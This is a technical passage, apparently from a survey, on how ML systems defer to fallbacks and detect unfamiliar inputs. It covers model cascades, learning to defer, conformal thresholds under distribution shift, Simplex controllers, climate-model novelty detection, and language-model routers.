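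The cost can rise steeply if measuring confidence requires several answers. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measure how much a small language model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. If the small model generates k answers per question and a fraction r of questions is deferred to a large model, this cascade is cheaper than always calling the large model only if the large model costs more than k/(1 − r) times as much per answer. For ten answers and a deferral rate of 30%, it must cost more than 14.3 times as much. In one of their pairs, the large model was only about 12 times the size of the small one, so the cascade would probably have cost more than the large model alone, however well the signal worked.

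*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) concludes that routing works well when answer quality can be estimated accurately before a model answers, and cascading when it can be estimated accurately afterwards. It also derives a combined strategy that reconsiders all the remaining models after each answer.

Using more than two models in a cascade seems to add little accuracy. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) took a pool of eight language models and chose the best combinations of models and thresholds for a range of budgets. On five benchmarks, two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

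### When the primary model's confidence is enough

The usual cascade defers to the fallback when the primary model's confidence falls below a threshold. That confidence is evidence of how likely the primary model is to be right on an input, but not of how likely the fallback is. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that deferring by confidence is still optimal if ranking inputs by the primary model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the fallback. This holds, for example, when the fallback is equally reliable on every input. They also identify three cases in which deferring by confidence can fail.

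When the fallback is a specialist, a threshold on the primary model's confidence can send it the wrong inputs. Suppose the primary model has a 60% chance of being right about a dog and a 40% chance of being right about a car, while a dog specialist has chances of 95% and 10%. A threshold of 50% keeps the dog and sends the car to the specialist, even though the specialist is better than the primary model on the dog and worse on the car. Jitkrittum and colleagues created this situation with a small model trained on all of ImageNet and a larger one trained on every dog image but only 2% or 4% of the others. Deferring based on the small model's confidence did clearly worse than comparing the confidence of both models. When the larger model was trained on all the images, the two rules did about equally well.

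Noisy labels cause a different problem. If some classes have random labels, neither model can predict them better than chance. The primary model's confidence is low on these inputs, so the cascade also runs the fallback, whose prediction is no more accurate.

Shift can also make confidence misleading. In one experiment, some classes had 500 training images and the rest had 50, but all classes were equally common in the test. The larger model did better on the classes that were rare in training, but confidence alone was not enough to identify which inputs would benefit from the larger model.

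Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network on held-out labelled data to predict the gain from using the fallback, given only the primary model's class probabilities. Comparing both models' confidence would require running the fallback on every input, which would defeat the purpose of a cascade. One version of the network learns a target of +1 if only the fallback is right, −1 if only the primary model is right, and 0 otherwise. The learned rules beat confidence-based routing in all three settings. But the version trained on these three targets overfitted its training data with a specialist trained on 8% of the non-dog images, where the gain was harder to predict. The researchers tested only a shift in class frequencies and left out-of-distribution inputs to future work.

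Bouchard's analysis shows how much a confidence score loses when it also predicts the fallback's errors. For a two-model cascade, the gain in accuracy over deferring the same share of inputs at random, averaged over all deferral rates, is

p₁(1 − p₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of the primary and fallback models. AUROC₁ and AUROC₂ measure how well the primary model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones for the primary and fallback models, respectively. With accuracies of 70% and 85% and an AUROC₁ of 0.80, the average gain is 6.3 points if the primary model's confidence is unrelated to the fallback's errors. If AUROC₂ is 0.75, the gain is only 3.1 points, even though the confidence is just as good at identifying the primary model's errors.

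When some questions are hard for both models, most of the gain from a fallback comes from questions of intermediate difficulty. Easy questions don't need the fallback, and it fails on the hardest ones too. Pishehvar and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They ranked the problems by the number of steps in the reference solution. This ranking had an AUROC of only 0.522 for predicting whether the large model would correct the small model's error.

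*System Switch* (2026) tests fast decision models that can hand decisions to a slower reasoning model. Deferring by confidence beat random deferral only when the fast model's confidence was informative. Among models without task-specific training, the most accurate ones did not have informative confidence. Even a fallback with 50% accuracy helped one fast model. Sending the fallback the 30% of decisions in which the fast model was least confident gave an accuracy of 67%, 13 points higher than sending a random 30%. For another fast model, which was trained for the task, deferring by confidence to a weaker reasoning model also beat random deferral but never beat the fast model alone. A useful router must therefore beat both random deferral and the fast model alone.

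### Learning to defer

The rules so far apply to a primary model that is already trained. In learning to defer, engineers train the classifier and the deferral rule together, using examples that include an expert's answers. Training can then focus the classifier on the inputs that the expert handles badly.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add one output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. For an input with correct label y, the training loss is

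−ln p_y(x) − [expert is right] × ln p_defer(x)

where the bracket is 1 if the expert's answer is right and 0 if not. When the expert is wrong, only the correct label lowers the loss. When the expert is right, raising either the correct label's probability or that of "defer" lowers it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training gives each label a probability proportional to its true probability, and gives "defer" one proportional to the expert's chance of being right. If the likeliest label has a probability of 0.7 and the expert is right 90% of the time on such inputs, their outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the system defers. This is the ideal rule with a switching cost of zero.

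One test used small photographs from CIFAR-10 and an expert simulated from the labels that about fifty people had given each image. The expert alone was right on 95.2% of images. A jointly trained system reached 96.3%, with the classifier answering about half of the images and getting 99.2% of those right. A rule that compared separately trained estimates of the classifier's and the expert's reliability reached 95.1%, no better than the expert alone. Joint training helped more when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew only five of the ten classes, it reached 70.1%, against 62.3% for the separate estimates.

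A combined system can also treat one group worse than either of its parts does. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as offensive than other tweets were. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 for a system that chose between them by confidence. An operator therefore needs to check error rates by group for the whole system.

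These methods learn the expert's reliability from past answers, which is a problem if that reliability changes. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier work assumes reliability is fixed, although people get tired. Their deferral rule also uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. It adapted to changes in reliability better than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. The rule requires prompt feedback on the expert's answers, which many applications lack.

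### Combining likely error with unfamiliarity

Abstaining systems often have two reasons to reject an input: the model may be unsure between known labels, or the input may be unlike anything in training. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best way to combine them. The system should reject x if

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max over y of P(y | x)) + c_out × p_ood(x)/p_id(x) > c_in

Here c_in is the cost of rejecting a familiar input, and c_out is the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one. Both also account for the share of unfamiliar inputs and any limit on rejections. The first term in the sum is the likely error on a familiar input. The second is the density ratio from the first section, which is the ideal OOD score. If c_out is zero, this is Chow's rule. If the two costs add up to 1, the decision depends only on the density ratio.

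With both costs at 0.1, an input with a 5% chance of error and a density ratio of 0.2 scores 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so the system accepts it. If the ratio is 1 instead, the score is 0.14 and the system rejects the input, even though the model is just as confident. The formula doesn't include the fallback's error rate, so it is a rule for abstaining, or for using a fallback that is about equally good on all inputs.

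Routing by confidence alone can send the wrong inputs to the fallback. Suppose a picture has a 9% chance of showing a cat, a 1% chance of showing a dog and a 90% chance of showing an airplane. A perfect cat-and-dog classifier divides all the probability between its two labels, so it assigns "cat" a probability of 90%. A second picture certainly shows one of the two animals, and the classifier assigns "cat" the correct probability of 60%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the system keeps the first picture, which is probably an airplane, and sends the second to the fallback.

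In practice, engineers have to replace the density ratio with an existing OOD score, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose. Narasimhan and colleagues tested two such scores on ImageNet with eight sets of unfamiliar images. Their measure averages the loss from accepted errors over different rejection rates, so lower is better. With one score, the combined rule beat plain confidence on five of the eight sets (0.145 against 0.241 on photographs of celebrities, for example), but with the other it lost on all eight. Half the test images were unfamiliar, a hundred times the share in the worked example above, which makes false alarms look much less important than they usually are.

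### Conformal thresholds and shift

All these rules need a threshold, and a confidence threshold of 0.8 does not by itself limit errors to 20%. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold that does limit errors, provided the new data resembles those examples.

Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, apply it to language models answering multiple-choice questions. The first model answers each question 16 times, and an option's score is the share of attempts that did not choose it. Calibration then has three steps:

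1. Record the score of the correct option for each of n labelled questions.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the accepted chance of missing the correct option.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new question, the system keeps every option that scores at or below the threshold. If the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order, there is at least a 90% probability that the system keeps the correct option.

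The cascade accepts the first model's answer if exactly one option is left, and otherwise calls the next model. Suppose option A received 10 of the 16 answers, B received 4, and C and D received one each. Their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only A, so the cascade accepts A. A threshold of 0.8 leaves both A and B, so the cascade calls the next model. A smaller α raises the threshold and generally sends more questions to the next model. If no option is left, Dou and colleagues treat the question as out of distribution and also send it to the next model.

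The probability that a cascade of K models accepts a single remaining option and that option is wrong is at most Kα. This limits errors as a share of all questions, so if the first model accepts only 20% of questions and α is 0.05, up to a quarter of its accepted answers could be wrong. If the last model still has several options left, the system returns that model's most frequent answer with no guarantee. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026) derives a similar limit, also as a share of all inputs, for numerical predictions that have to be compared with a cut-off.

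In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) use a router that decides from the input alone whether a simple model can replace a complex one without losing too much accuracy. They aim to limit the share of bad replacements among the inputs the simple model actually receives. For each candidate threshold, they count the bad replacements in a calibration set and compute an upper confidence limit on their true share. With no bad replacements among 300, that limit is 0.76% at 90% confidence. They then choose the lowest threshold that passes. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so the real confidence can be below 90%. Starting with a strict threshold and loosening it until the first failure would avoid this problem.

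Distribution shift breaks all these guarantees, because the calibration examples no longer represent the new inputs. Suppose a cascade accepts wrong answers on 4% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the overall rate is 4.4%, within a limit of 5%. If 20% are unfamiliar, the rate rises to 11.2%, and the threshold alone does not show that the limit has been exceeded.

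Real failures can be much larger. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, using conformal sets meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time. Four of the five met the target on test data from the original source. On hospital records from another source, the sets contained the correct label only 21% to 25% of the time. With two labels, a set that misses the correct one is either empty or contains only the wrong one. In the second case, a cascade would accept the wrong label as certain.

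Versions of conformal prediction for covariate shift reweight the calibration examples, but they need the same hard-to-estimate ratio Q(x)/P(x) as importance weighting. *RouteNLP* (2026) sets the thresholds of a language-model cascade from 500 examples per task and model. It recommends treating conformal thresholds as a starting point and monitoring the system in production, which can be done with the batch tests described earlier. After an alarm, the safest way to restore the guarantee is to collect new labelled examples and recalibrate.

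## Choosing the fallback and handing over to it

The rules in the last section compare the primary model with an existing fallback. An engineer choosing a fallback can look for behaviour simple enough to verify, training data unlike the primary model's, or wider uncertainty estimates. A fallback can also be safer because it can do less damage. For this reason, some language-model services, covered later, send risky requests to a model with fewer dangerous abilities.

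### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but separate switching logic hands control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state that the simple one couldn't recover from. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

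Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives sorting as an example. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The system runs the fast program in isolation, lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and sets a timer. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast program misses its deadline or fails the check, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final answer is correct even when the fast program is faulty.

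A controller's command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. But the system can predict the state the command would lead to, and reject the command if the simple controller couldn't recover from there. Switching at the machine's operating limits would be too late, which *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, compares to braking just before a wall. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the switch takes half a second, it has to begin at least 50 metres from the wall. For machines with more variables, Sha's method finds an ellipsoid of states within the operating limits. If the simple controller takes over inside the ellipsoid, the machine stays inside it and settles at its target.

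The Boeing 777 similarly pairs new, complex software for normal flight control with a simpler secondary controller, based on control laws that the Boeing 747 had used for over 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. Engineers also have to verify that faults in the normal controller can't corrupt the secondary one, and that the secondary one runs on time and works correctly despite every fault they have planned for.

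Simplex needs no out-of-distribution (OOD) detector because it tests where an action would lead, not whether the input is unusual. But this test needs an accurate measurement of the machine's state. If a learned vision system misses an obstacle in fog, the predicted state looks safe and Simplex doesn't switch to the fallback.

### Failing on different inputs

A second program is not automatically a good use of the budget. Foo's slides model a program's reliability as e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it. With a complexity of 1 and a budget of 10, one program has a reliability of 90.5%. If three teams split the budget and the system takes a majority vote of their programs, reliability falls to 83.3%, even if the programs fail independently. (With a budget of 100, the vote does better than the single program.)

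According to the formula, a simpler fallback makes the system more reliable. Suppose half the budget of 10 goes to the primary program and half to the fallback, and a perfect check decides when to switch. The reliability is 99.6% if the fallback has a tenth of the primary program's complexity, and 96.7% if the two are equally complex.

These figures assume that failures are independent, and Foo notes that no method can guarantee this for separately written programs. The table shows why independence matters by varying the overlap between the errors of two models that are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs.

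| | Same errors | Independent errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the primary model wrong | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Only the fallback wrong | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Both models right | 900 | 810 | 800 |
| Errors left by a perfect router | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a primary model and a fallback are each correct on 90% of 1,000 inputs. A perfect router picks a correct model whenever there is one, leaving only the errors that both models make. A more realistic router might divert half of the inputs the primary model gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right. If the two models make the same errors, accuracy doesn't change. If their errors are independent, the fallback corrects 45 of the 50 diverted errors and gets about 5 of the 45 other diverted inputs wrong, for a net gain of about 40 correct answers.

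The models' separate accuracies are the same in every column, so engineers have to run both models on the same labelled inputs to find how much their errors overlap. Those inputs should include shifted ones, because models whose errors are independent on familiar data may fail together on unfamiliar data. Earlier sections gave examples, such as finetuned copies of one foundation model that agreed too often, and classifiers that all learned the same shortcut from celebrity photographs. Sharing a camera can also cause models to fail on the same inputs.

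### Switching off corrections in a climate model

A fallback based on physics doesn't share a learned model's training data. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, combined the two in a climate model with a grid spacing of about 200 kilometres. Such a model is cheap to run but biased, because thunderstorms are smaller than its grid cells. The team trained a neural network to correct it towards a simulation with a 3-kilometre grid. In each column of the atmosphere,

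rate of change = f + η(x) g(x)

where x describes the column, f is the physics and g is the learned correction. The detector's output η(x) is 1 for a familiar column and 0 for an unfamiliar one, so an unfamiliar column runs on physics alone. The detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data without any unfamiliar examples.

The detector matters because each correction changes the atmosphere that the network receives at the next step, so a small error can lead to a state less like its training data and then to a larger error. In the first experiments, the model with wind corrections crashed after 38 simulated days, while the same model with a detector ran for the full year.

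The team later discovered that its software had applied the wind corrections upside down, with the correction for the lowest level at the top of the atmosphere. After the team fixed this, the model no longer crashed, so the detector was less necessary than the first experiments had suggested. It still helped when the experiments were repeated in 2023. The table shows errors over a simulated year. Errors for the corrected runs are averages over four networks trained from different random starting points.

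| Model | Columns on physics alone | Upper-air temperature (K) | Lower-air temperature (K) | Rain and snow (mm/day) | Water in the air (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics alone | 100% | 2.48 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Corrections always on | 0% | 3.30 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Detector: temperature range | 0.6% | 3.04 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
| Detector: temperature and humidity patterns | 20.6% | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

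Physics alone was better than constant correction on two measures and worse on the other two. Switching between them with the best detector gave lower errors than either on all four measures, though only slightly lower for lower-air temperature. Switching halved the upper-air error compared with the better alternative, probably because it kept the atmosphere in states where the corrections worked. It also roughly halved the share of unfamiliar columns. A router for unrelated photographs can't produce this benefit, because how it handles one photograph doesn't affect the next.

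The range detector flagged a column only if one of its temperatures fell outside the range in the training data. It helped little, because a column can have an unusual pattern even when every temperature in it is within that range.

### Three switching signals for video streaming

A video player has to choose a resolution for each few seconds of video. Pensieve is a neural network that learned to make this choice by trial and error. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) paired it with a simple default that chooses based on how much video the player has already stored. Pensieve beat the default under network conditions like those in its training data. Under other conditions, it usually did worse than the default, and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

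Rotman and colleagues compared three signals for switching to the default:

- Novelty: a one-class support vector machine checks whether recent network speeds resemble the training data.
- Disagreement about actions: five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, give different probabilities to the available resolutions.
- Disagreement about value: five networks differ in their predictions of the future viewing quality under a single copy of Pensieve.

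They set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar networks, somewhat worse than Pensieve alone but better than the default. They tested 30 mismatched pairs of training and test data, drawn from two real and four synthetic collections of network speeds. All three signals improved on Pensieve's worst, average and median scores. Novelty detection had the highest worst-case and average scores, and value disagreement had the highest single score.

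Action disagreement still gave a worse average score than random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even on familiar networks. Matching the other versions' performance on those networks then required a loose threshold, which missed real shifts. The novelty detector also took less than eight seconds to train, compared with about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve and four for each value network.

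### Robots that choose or plan a fallback

A single default fallback is often not enough for a robot, because the safe response depends on the surroundings. For example, a drone may be able to land on a burning roof. *Simplex*-style limits on speed and position don't rule this out, because the state the controller tracks doesn't include the fire.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) describes AESOP, a system that divides the decision between a fast model and a slow one. The fast model turns each observation into an embedding and compares it with embeddings of the robot's past experience. If even the closest match is too different, the slow model, a large language model, receives a description of the scene. It either selects one of several recovery regions, such as an empty field, or classifies the anomaly as harmless,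 in which case the mission continues.

The fast check runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over a network, which implies that a GPT-4 query takes about 18 seconds. AESOP therefore assumes a maximum waiting time and, while it waits for the language model, follows only paths that keep both the mission and the recovery regions within reach. As a result, false alarms do fairly little harm, which is important because the check runs so often. If 5% of ordinary observations set it off, it would raise an average of one false alarm a second.

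AESOP's engineers have to define the recovery regions in advance. FORTRESS (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*) generates them during normal operation. A vision-language model looks for places that fit a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", and the robot stores their coordinates. Another model lists possible hazards, such as injury to a worker. When a monitor raises an alarm, a path planner can use the stored coordinates immediately.

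The planner also has to avoid hazards on the way. FORTRESS embeds a description of what is near each point on a possible path and measures the embedding's distance from each listed hazard. It treats the point as unsafe if a distance is below a threshold calibrated on safe descriptions. The robot can therefore recognise a person on a ladder as a hazard, even if its safe data includes people and ladders separately.

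In tests on descriptions from a walking robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe descriptions) of 0.90 with the best of three embedding models, compared with 0.87 for o3-mini, the best language model queried directly. The choice of embedding model mattered more. The other two scored 0.73 and 0.66, and a different embedding model did best on synthetic boat data. With its best embedding model, FORTRESS still missed 18% of unsafe descriptions, while o4-mini missed none but wrongly flagged 30% of safe ones. The main advantage of FORTRESS is that its checks are fast enough for a moving robot.

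### Blending instead of switching

All these systems choose one course of action at a time. *TrustMix* instead blends the primary model's predictions with a fallback distribution:

p(y | x) = T(x) p_f(y | x) + (1 − T(x)) p₀(y | x)

Here p_f is the primary model's prediction, p₀ is the fallback's, and T(x) is a trust weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on D(x), the Mahalanobis distance of the input's features from the training average:

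T(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(g(D(x))))

The function g is a small neural network with only positive weights and activation functions that never decrease, so its output can't fall as D rises. Trust therefore can't rise with distance, and it approaches zero for extremely unusual inputs.

For numerical predictions, the default fallback is a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, taken from the primary model's own predictions on its training data. If the primary model predicts f with standard deviation σ_f, the blend has

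mean = T f + (1 − T) μ₀

variance = T σ_f² + (1 − T) σ₀² + T(1 − T)(f − μ₀)²

Suppose a model estimates a person's age as 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and its training predictions averaged 35 with a standard deviation of 20. At a trust weight of 0.8, the blended estimate is 55 with a standard deviation of 14. At 0.2, it is 40 with a standard deviation of 21. The last term in the variance adds uncertainty when the model and the fallback disagree.

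For classification, the method blends logits instead of probabilities. It gives each logit a mean μ and variance σ², then applies the softmax to μ/√(1 + π²σ²/8), so uncertain logits have less influence. A simpler version that blended the class probabilities with a uniform distribution was much worse calibrated on ImageNet.

Training leaves the primary model unchanged and needs no OOD examples. It adjusts g and a few scaling parameters to maximize the probability of the correct answers in a held-out validation set. This works because the validation set includes some inputs that are further from the training average, which the model tends to predict less well. Removing the furthest validation inputs usually harmed performance on shifted data more than removing the same number at random.

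The table shows the average negative log of the probability density given to the correct answer on shifted data, where lower is better. Each figure is a median over ten runs.

| Task and shift | Primary model | Best other method | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather: new places and seasons | 1.64 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Ship engine power: unusual conditions | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Faces: corrupted photographs | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
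| Review scores: Amazon to Yelp | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

On the face photographs, widening the model's uncertainty with distance was enough to produce most of the improvement, and the best other method did only this. In classification, TrustMix mainly improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29 to 19 percentage points, though a simpler recalibration method was statistically tied at 23. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the probability it gave to correct answers on corrupted images was no better than the primary model's.

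The results also depend on the fallback. In a synthetic test where the correct distribution far from the training data was known, the loss was 11.29 for the primary model, 0.71 with the default fallback and 0.66 with the correct distribution as the fallback. The default worked well there, but it assumes that outcomes far from the training data vary about as much as those in it, which could be badly wrong in other settings.

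Blending the two models' predictions limits the loss when the primary model is wrong. If the primary model gives the correct class a probability of 0.0001 and the fallback gives it 0.1, a mixture with a trust weight of 0.8 on the primary model gives it 0.02, which reduces the log loss from 9.2 to 3.9. If the primary model instead gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the same mixture raises the loss only from 0.01 to 0.21. But at that weight the most likely class usually stays the same, so blending does little for a system that must return a single label.

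Many outputs can't be averaged. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their commands drives the machine into it. Blending also loses a Simplex system's guarantee, because engineers verified the simple controller for sole control. Even where averaging makes sense, it may make little difference. In the early climate runs, which still had the wind error, Sanford and colleagues replaced the detector's on-off switch with a linear ramp. The lower-air temperature error fell from 1.58 K to between 1.45 and 1.53 K, but the error for water in the air rose slightly.

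### Handing over and handing back

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to plan the response to a monitor's alerts before deployment, including the immediate action and the steps to fix the cause. The plan has to allow for delay. A half-second delay added 10 metres to the braking car's stopping distance, and an 18-second wait for a language model would add 360 metres at the same speed. If the fallback is slow, the system needs answers prepared in advance, as in FORTRESS, or a safe action to take while it waits.

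The fallback may also lack context. The climate model avoids this problem because the physics and the correction work on the same atmosphere, so nothing has to be transferred. But a person who takes over a medical case or a half-finished task needs the original input, the recent history, any actions already under way and the reason for the alarm. Without this information, the handover can cause an error that neither the person nor the primary model would have made alone.

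A score that hovers near the threshold can make a system switch back and forth. Rotman and colleagues switched to the default only after several alarms in a row, three for novelty detection. If 5% of checks on a familiar network raised false alarms, independently of each other, a single-alarm rule would almost certainly switch during a video with 240 segments, like theirs. A three-alarm rule would switch about 3% of the time. Successive alarms are rarely independent, so the real figure would be higher, and waiting for three alarms takes about 12 seconds of video. A system can also use two thresholds, for example switching to the fallback when an OOD score exceeds 0.8 and returning only when it falls below 0.6.

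A low anomaly score is not always a good reason to return to the primary model. A drone that has landed in a field may record ordinary images of grass while the hazard that made it land is still there. AESOP resumes the mission only if the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless. For a lasting shift, such as a hospital's new scanner, engineers should test the primary model on labelled examples from the new source before they restore it. They can run it in the background and collect its answers while the system still uses the fallback's.

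Human fallbacks have limited capacity, and a shift can exhaust it quickly. If 10,000 inputs arrive each day and the router defers 2%, staff who can check 300 a day can easily handle the 200 they receive. If a shift raises the deferral rate to 10%, the backlog grows by 700 a day. Deferring only 300 would leave the primary model with 700 doubtful inputs a day, just when it is least reliable. An automatic fallback that declines or gives a cautious answer can handle the excess. People also make mistakes. In Sha's example of a patient who controls a painkiller pump, the patient is the component that engineers can't verify, and the rest of the system has to keep the patient safe.

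Operators can judge the deferral rate only if they know what it would be without a shift. The best climate detector flagged 2.6% of held-out reference data but 20.6% of columns in use, so most of its alarms were probably not routine false alarms. If the rate approaches 100%, the primary model contributes almost nothing. A very low rate may mean only that the detector is weak, as with the temperature-range check, which flagged 0.6%.

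The fallback needs regular tests because it may sit unused for months. SE-ML recommends the same testing, versioning and review for it as for the primary model, and warns that an untested fallback is worse than none. One practical test is to run the fallback on a small random sample of ordinary inputs without acting on its answers. Comparing its answers with the primary model's and with the correct labels also shows whether the two models have started to make the same errors.

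## Language-model routers and unfamiliar requests

Companies that serve language models often run several at once, because a small model can answer many requests as well as a large one for much less money. A router trained on past requests picks a model for each request. There is often no fixed primary model, but the difficulty from earlier sections remains, since a new request may be unlike any the router learned from.

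### How a learned router chooses

The router turns the request x into features, such as its topic, its length or an embedding of its text. For each model i it then predicts an error rate eᵢ(x), or the chance of a harmful answer if safety is the concern. It adds a charge for the model's price cᵢ and chooses the model with the lowest total:

eᵢ(x) + w cᵢ

The weight w is the drop in error that the operator requires for each extra cent. Suppose a small model costs 1 cent and has a predicted error rate of 12%, while a large model costs 5 cents and has one of 5%. If w is one percentage point per cent, predicted error plus weighted cost is 13 for the small model and 10 for the large one, so the router picks the large one. If w is two points per cent, the totals are 14 and 15, so the router picks the small one.

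The prediction is the hard part. An early method, which Moslem and Kelleher describe in their survey, finds similar past requests and looks up how often each model answered them correctly. IRT-Router borrows a formula from educational testing, which in its standard form is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the request's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the request separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, models with abilities of 2 and 0 have success rates of 98% and 88% on an easy request (b = −2), but 73% and 27% on a harder one (b = 1). RouteLLM instead learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers to predict whether a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. On one benchmark, it recovered half of the quality gap between the weak model and GPT-4 by sending 13% of the questions to GPT-4, compared with 49% for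 random routing.

Commercial routers work the same way. OpenAI's GPT-5, launched in August 2025, included a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a complexity predictor to decide whether a cheap model is enough for the current step. If it isn't, the router chooses among the most capable models.

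Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that rates a request's complexity and a router that then weighs expected quality against price. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Some practitioners doubted that the stakes score would remain reliable over a long agent session. In such a session, a message like "yes, go ahead" looks simple even if it approves deleting a database.

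### How routers fail

In their survey, Moslem and Kelleher list four ways in which routers fail, starting with distribution shift. A router that looks up the most similar past requests always finds some, even if they are very different, so it makes a prediction for any request. They found few methods explicitly tested on shifted requests. One is BEST-Route, which chooses both a model and the number of answers to sample from it. On requests from outside its training distribution, it cut costs by 60% and lost 1.6% in quality. An older method lost 5.9% in quality for the same saving, and two others never reduced costs.

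Dann and colleagues trained a router for a narrower kind of shift, in which the training domains stay the same but their proportions change. They proved that its performance stays close to that of a router given the new proportions. The proof doesn't cover domains missing from the training data.

A router can also go out of date when the pool of models changes. It has no record of a new model's performance, and its record of an old model becomes wrong if the provider updates it. Such changes are a form of concept shift, so a batch test on the requests would not detect them. Some routers can add a model without retraining. ICL-Router, for instance, runs the new model on a representative set of questions and uses the results as a profile of its abilities. EmbedLLM, which learns a list of numbers to represent each model, has to be retrained to add a model.

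Routing errors also differ in severity. Sending an easy request to a strong model wastes money, but sending a hard one to a weak model can produce a wrong answer. Most routers combine the two errors in a single score, like the formula above. With w at one point per cent, that formula treats one wrong answer as equal to 25 unnecessary calls to the large model, whether the question was about a film or a drug dose. A worse mismatch appeared in one benchmark in the survey, where routers that went by the category of a request could send jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules) to weaker and less safe models, while reserving the strongest model for simple requests.

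The last failure is routing collapse, which Lai and Ye described in 2026. As the budget grows, routers choose the strongest and most expensive model more and more often, even when a cheaper one would do. This happens because routers learn to predict scores, while the decision depends on small differences between scores.

Suppose two models would both succeed on 90% of easy requests, and the router's prediction for each model has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the price charge puts the expensive model 10 points behind, the router picks it for about 8% of these requests. If a larger budget lets the operator reduce the charge to 2 points, the router picks the expensive model for about 39% of them, without improving the success rate.

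### A test with unfamiliar categories of harm

Safety routers are a hard test of generalisation because operators want them to work on attacks that nobody anticipated. Bhatti and Vaddina used published results from HELM Safety, in which 44 models had answered the same 393 harmful requests across seven categories, including copyright. Two language models had graded every answer, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either grader did.

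For each of the 44 models, a simple classifier trained on the words of the requests predicts whether that model would give a harmful answer. The router picks the model with the lowest predicted risk. One evaluation split the requests at random, so every category could appear in both training and test data. The other excluded whole categories from the training data.

The predictions separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.86 on random splits, but the AUROC fell to 0.65 on held-out categories. A classifier that has seen a category can learn which models handle it badly, but that knowledge doesn't help with requests from a new category.

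### Fair and hindsight baselines

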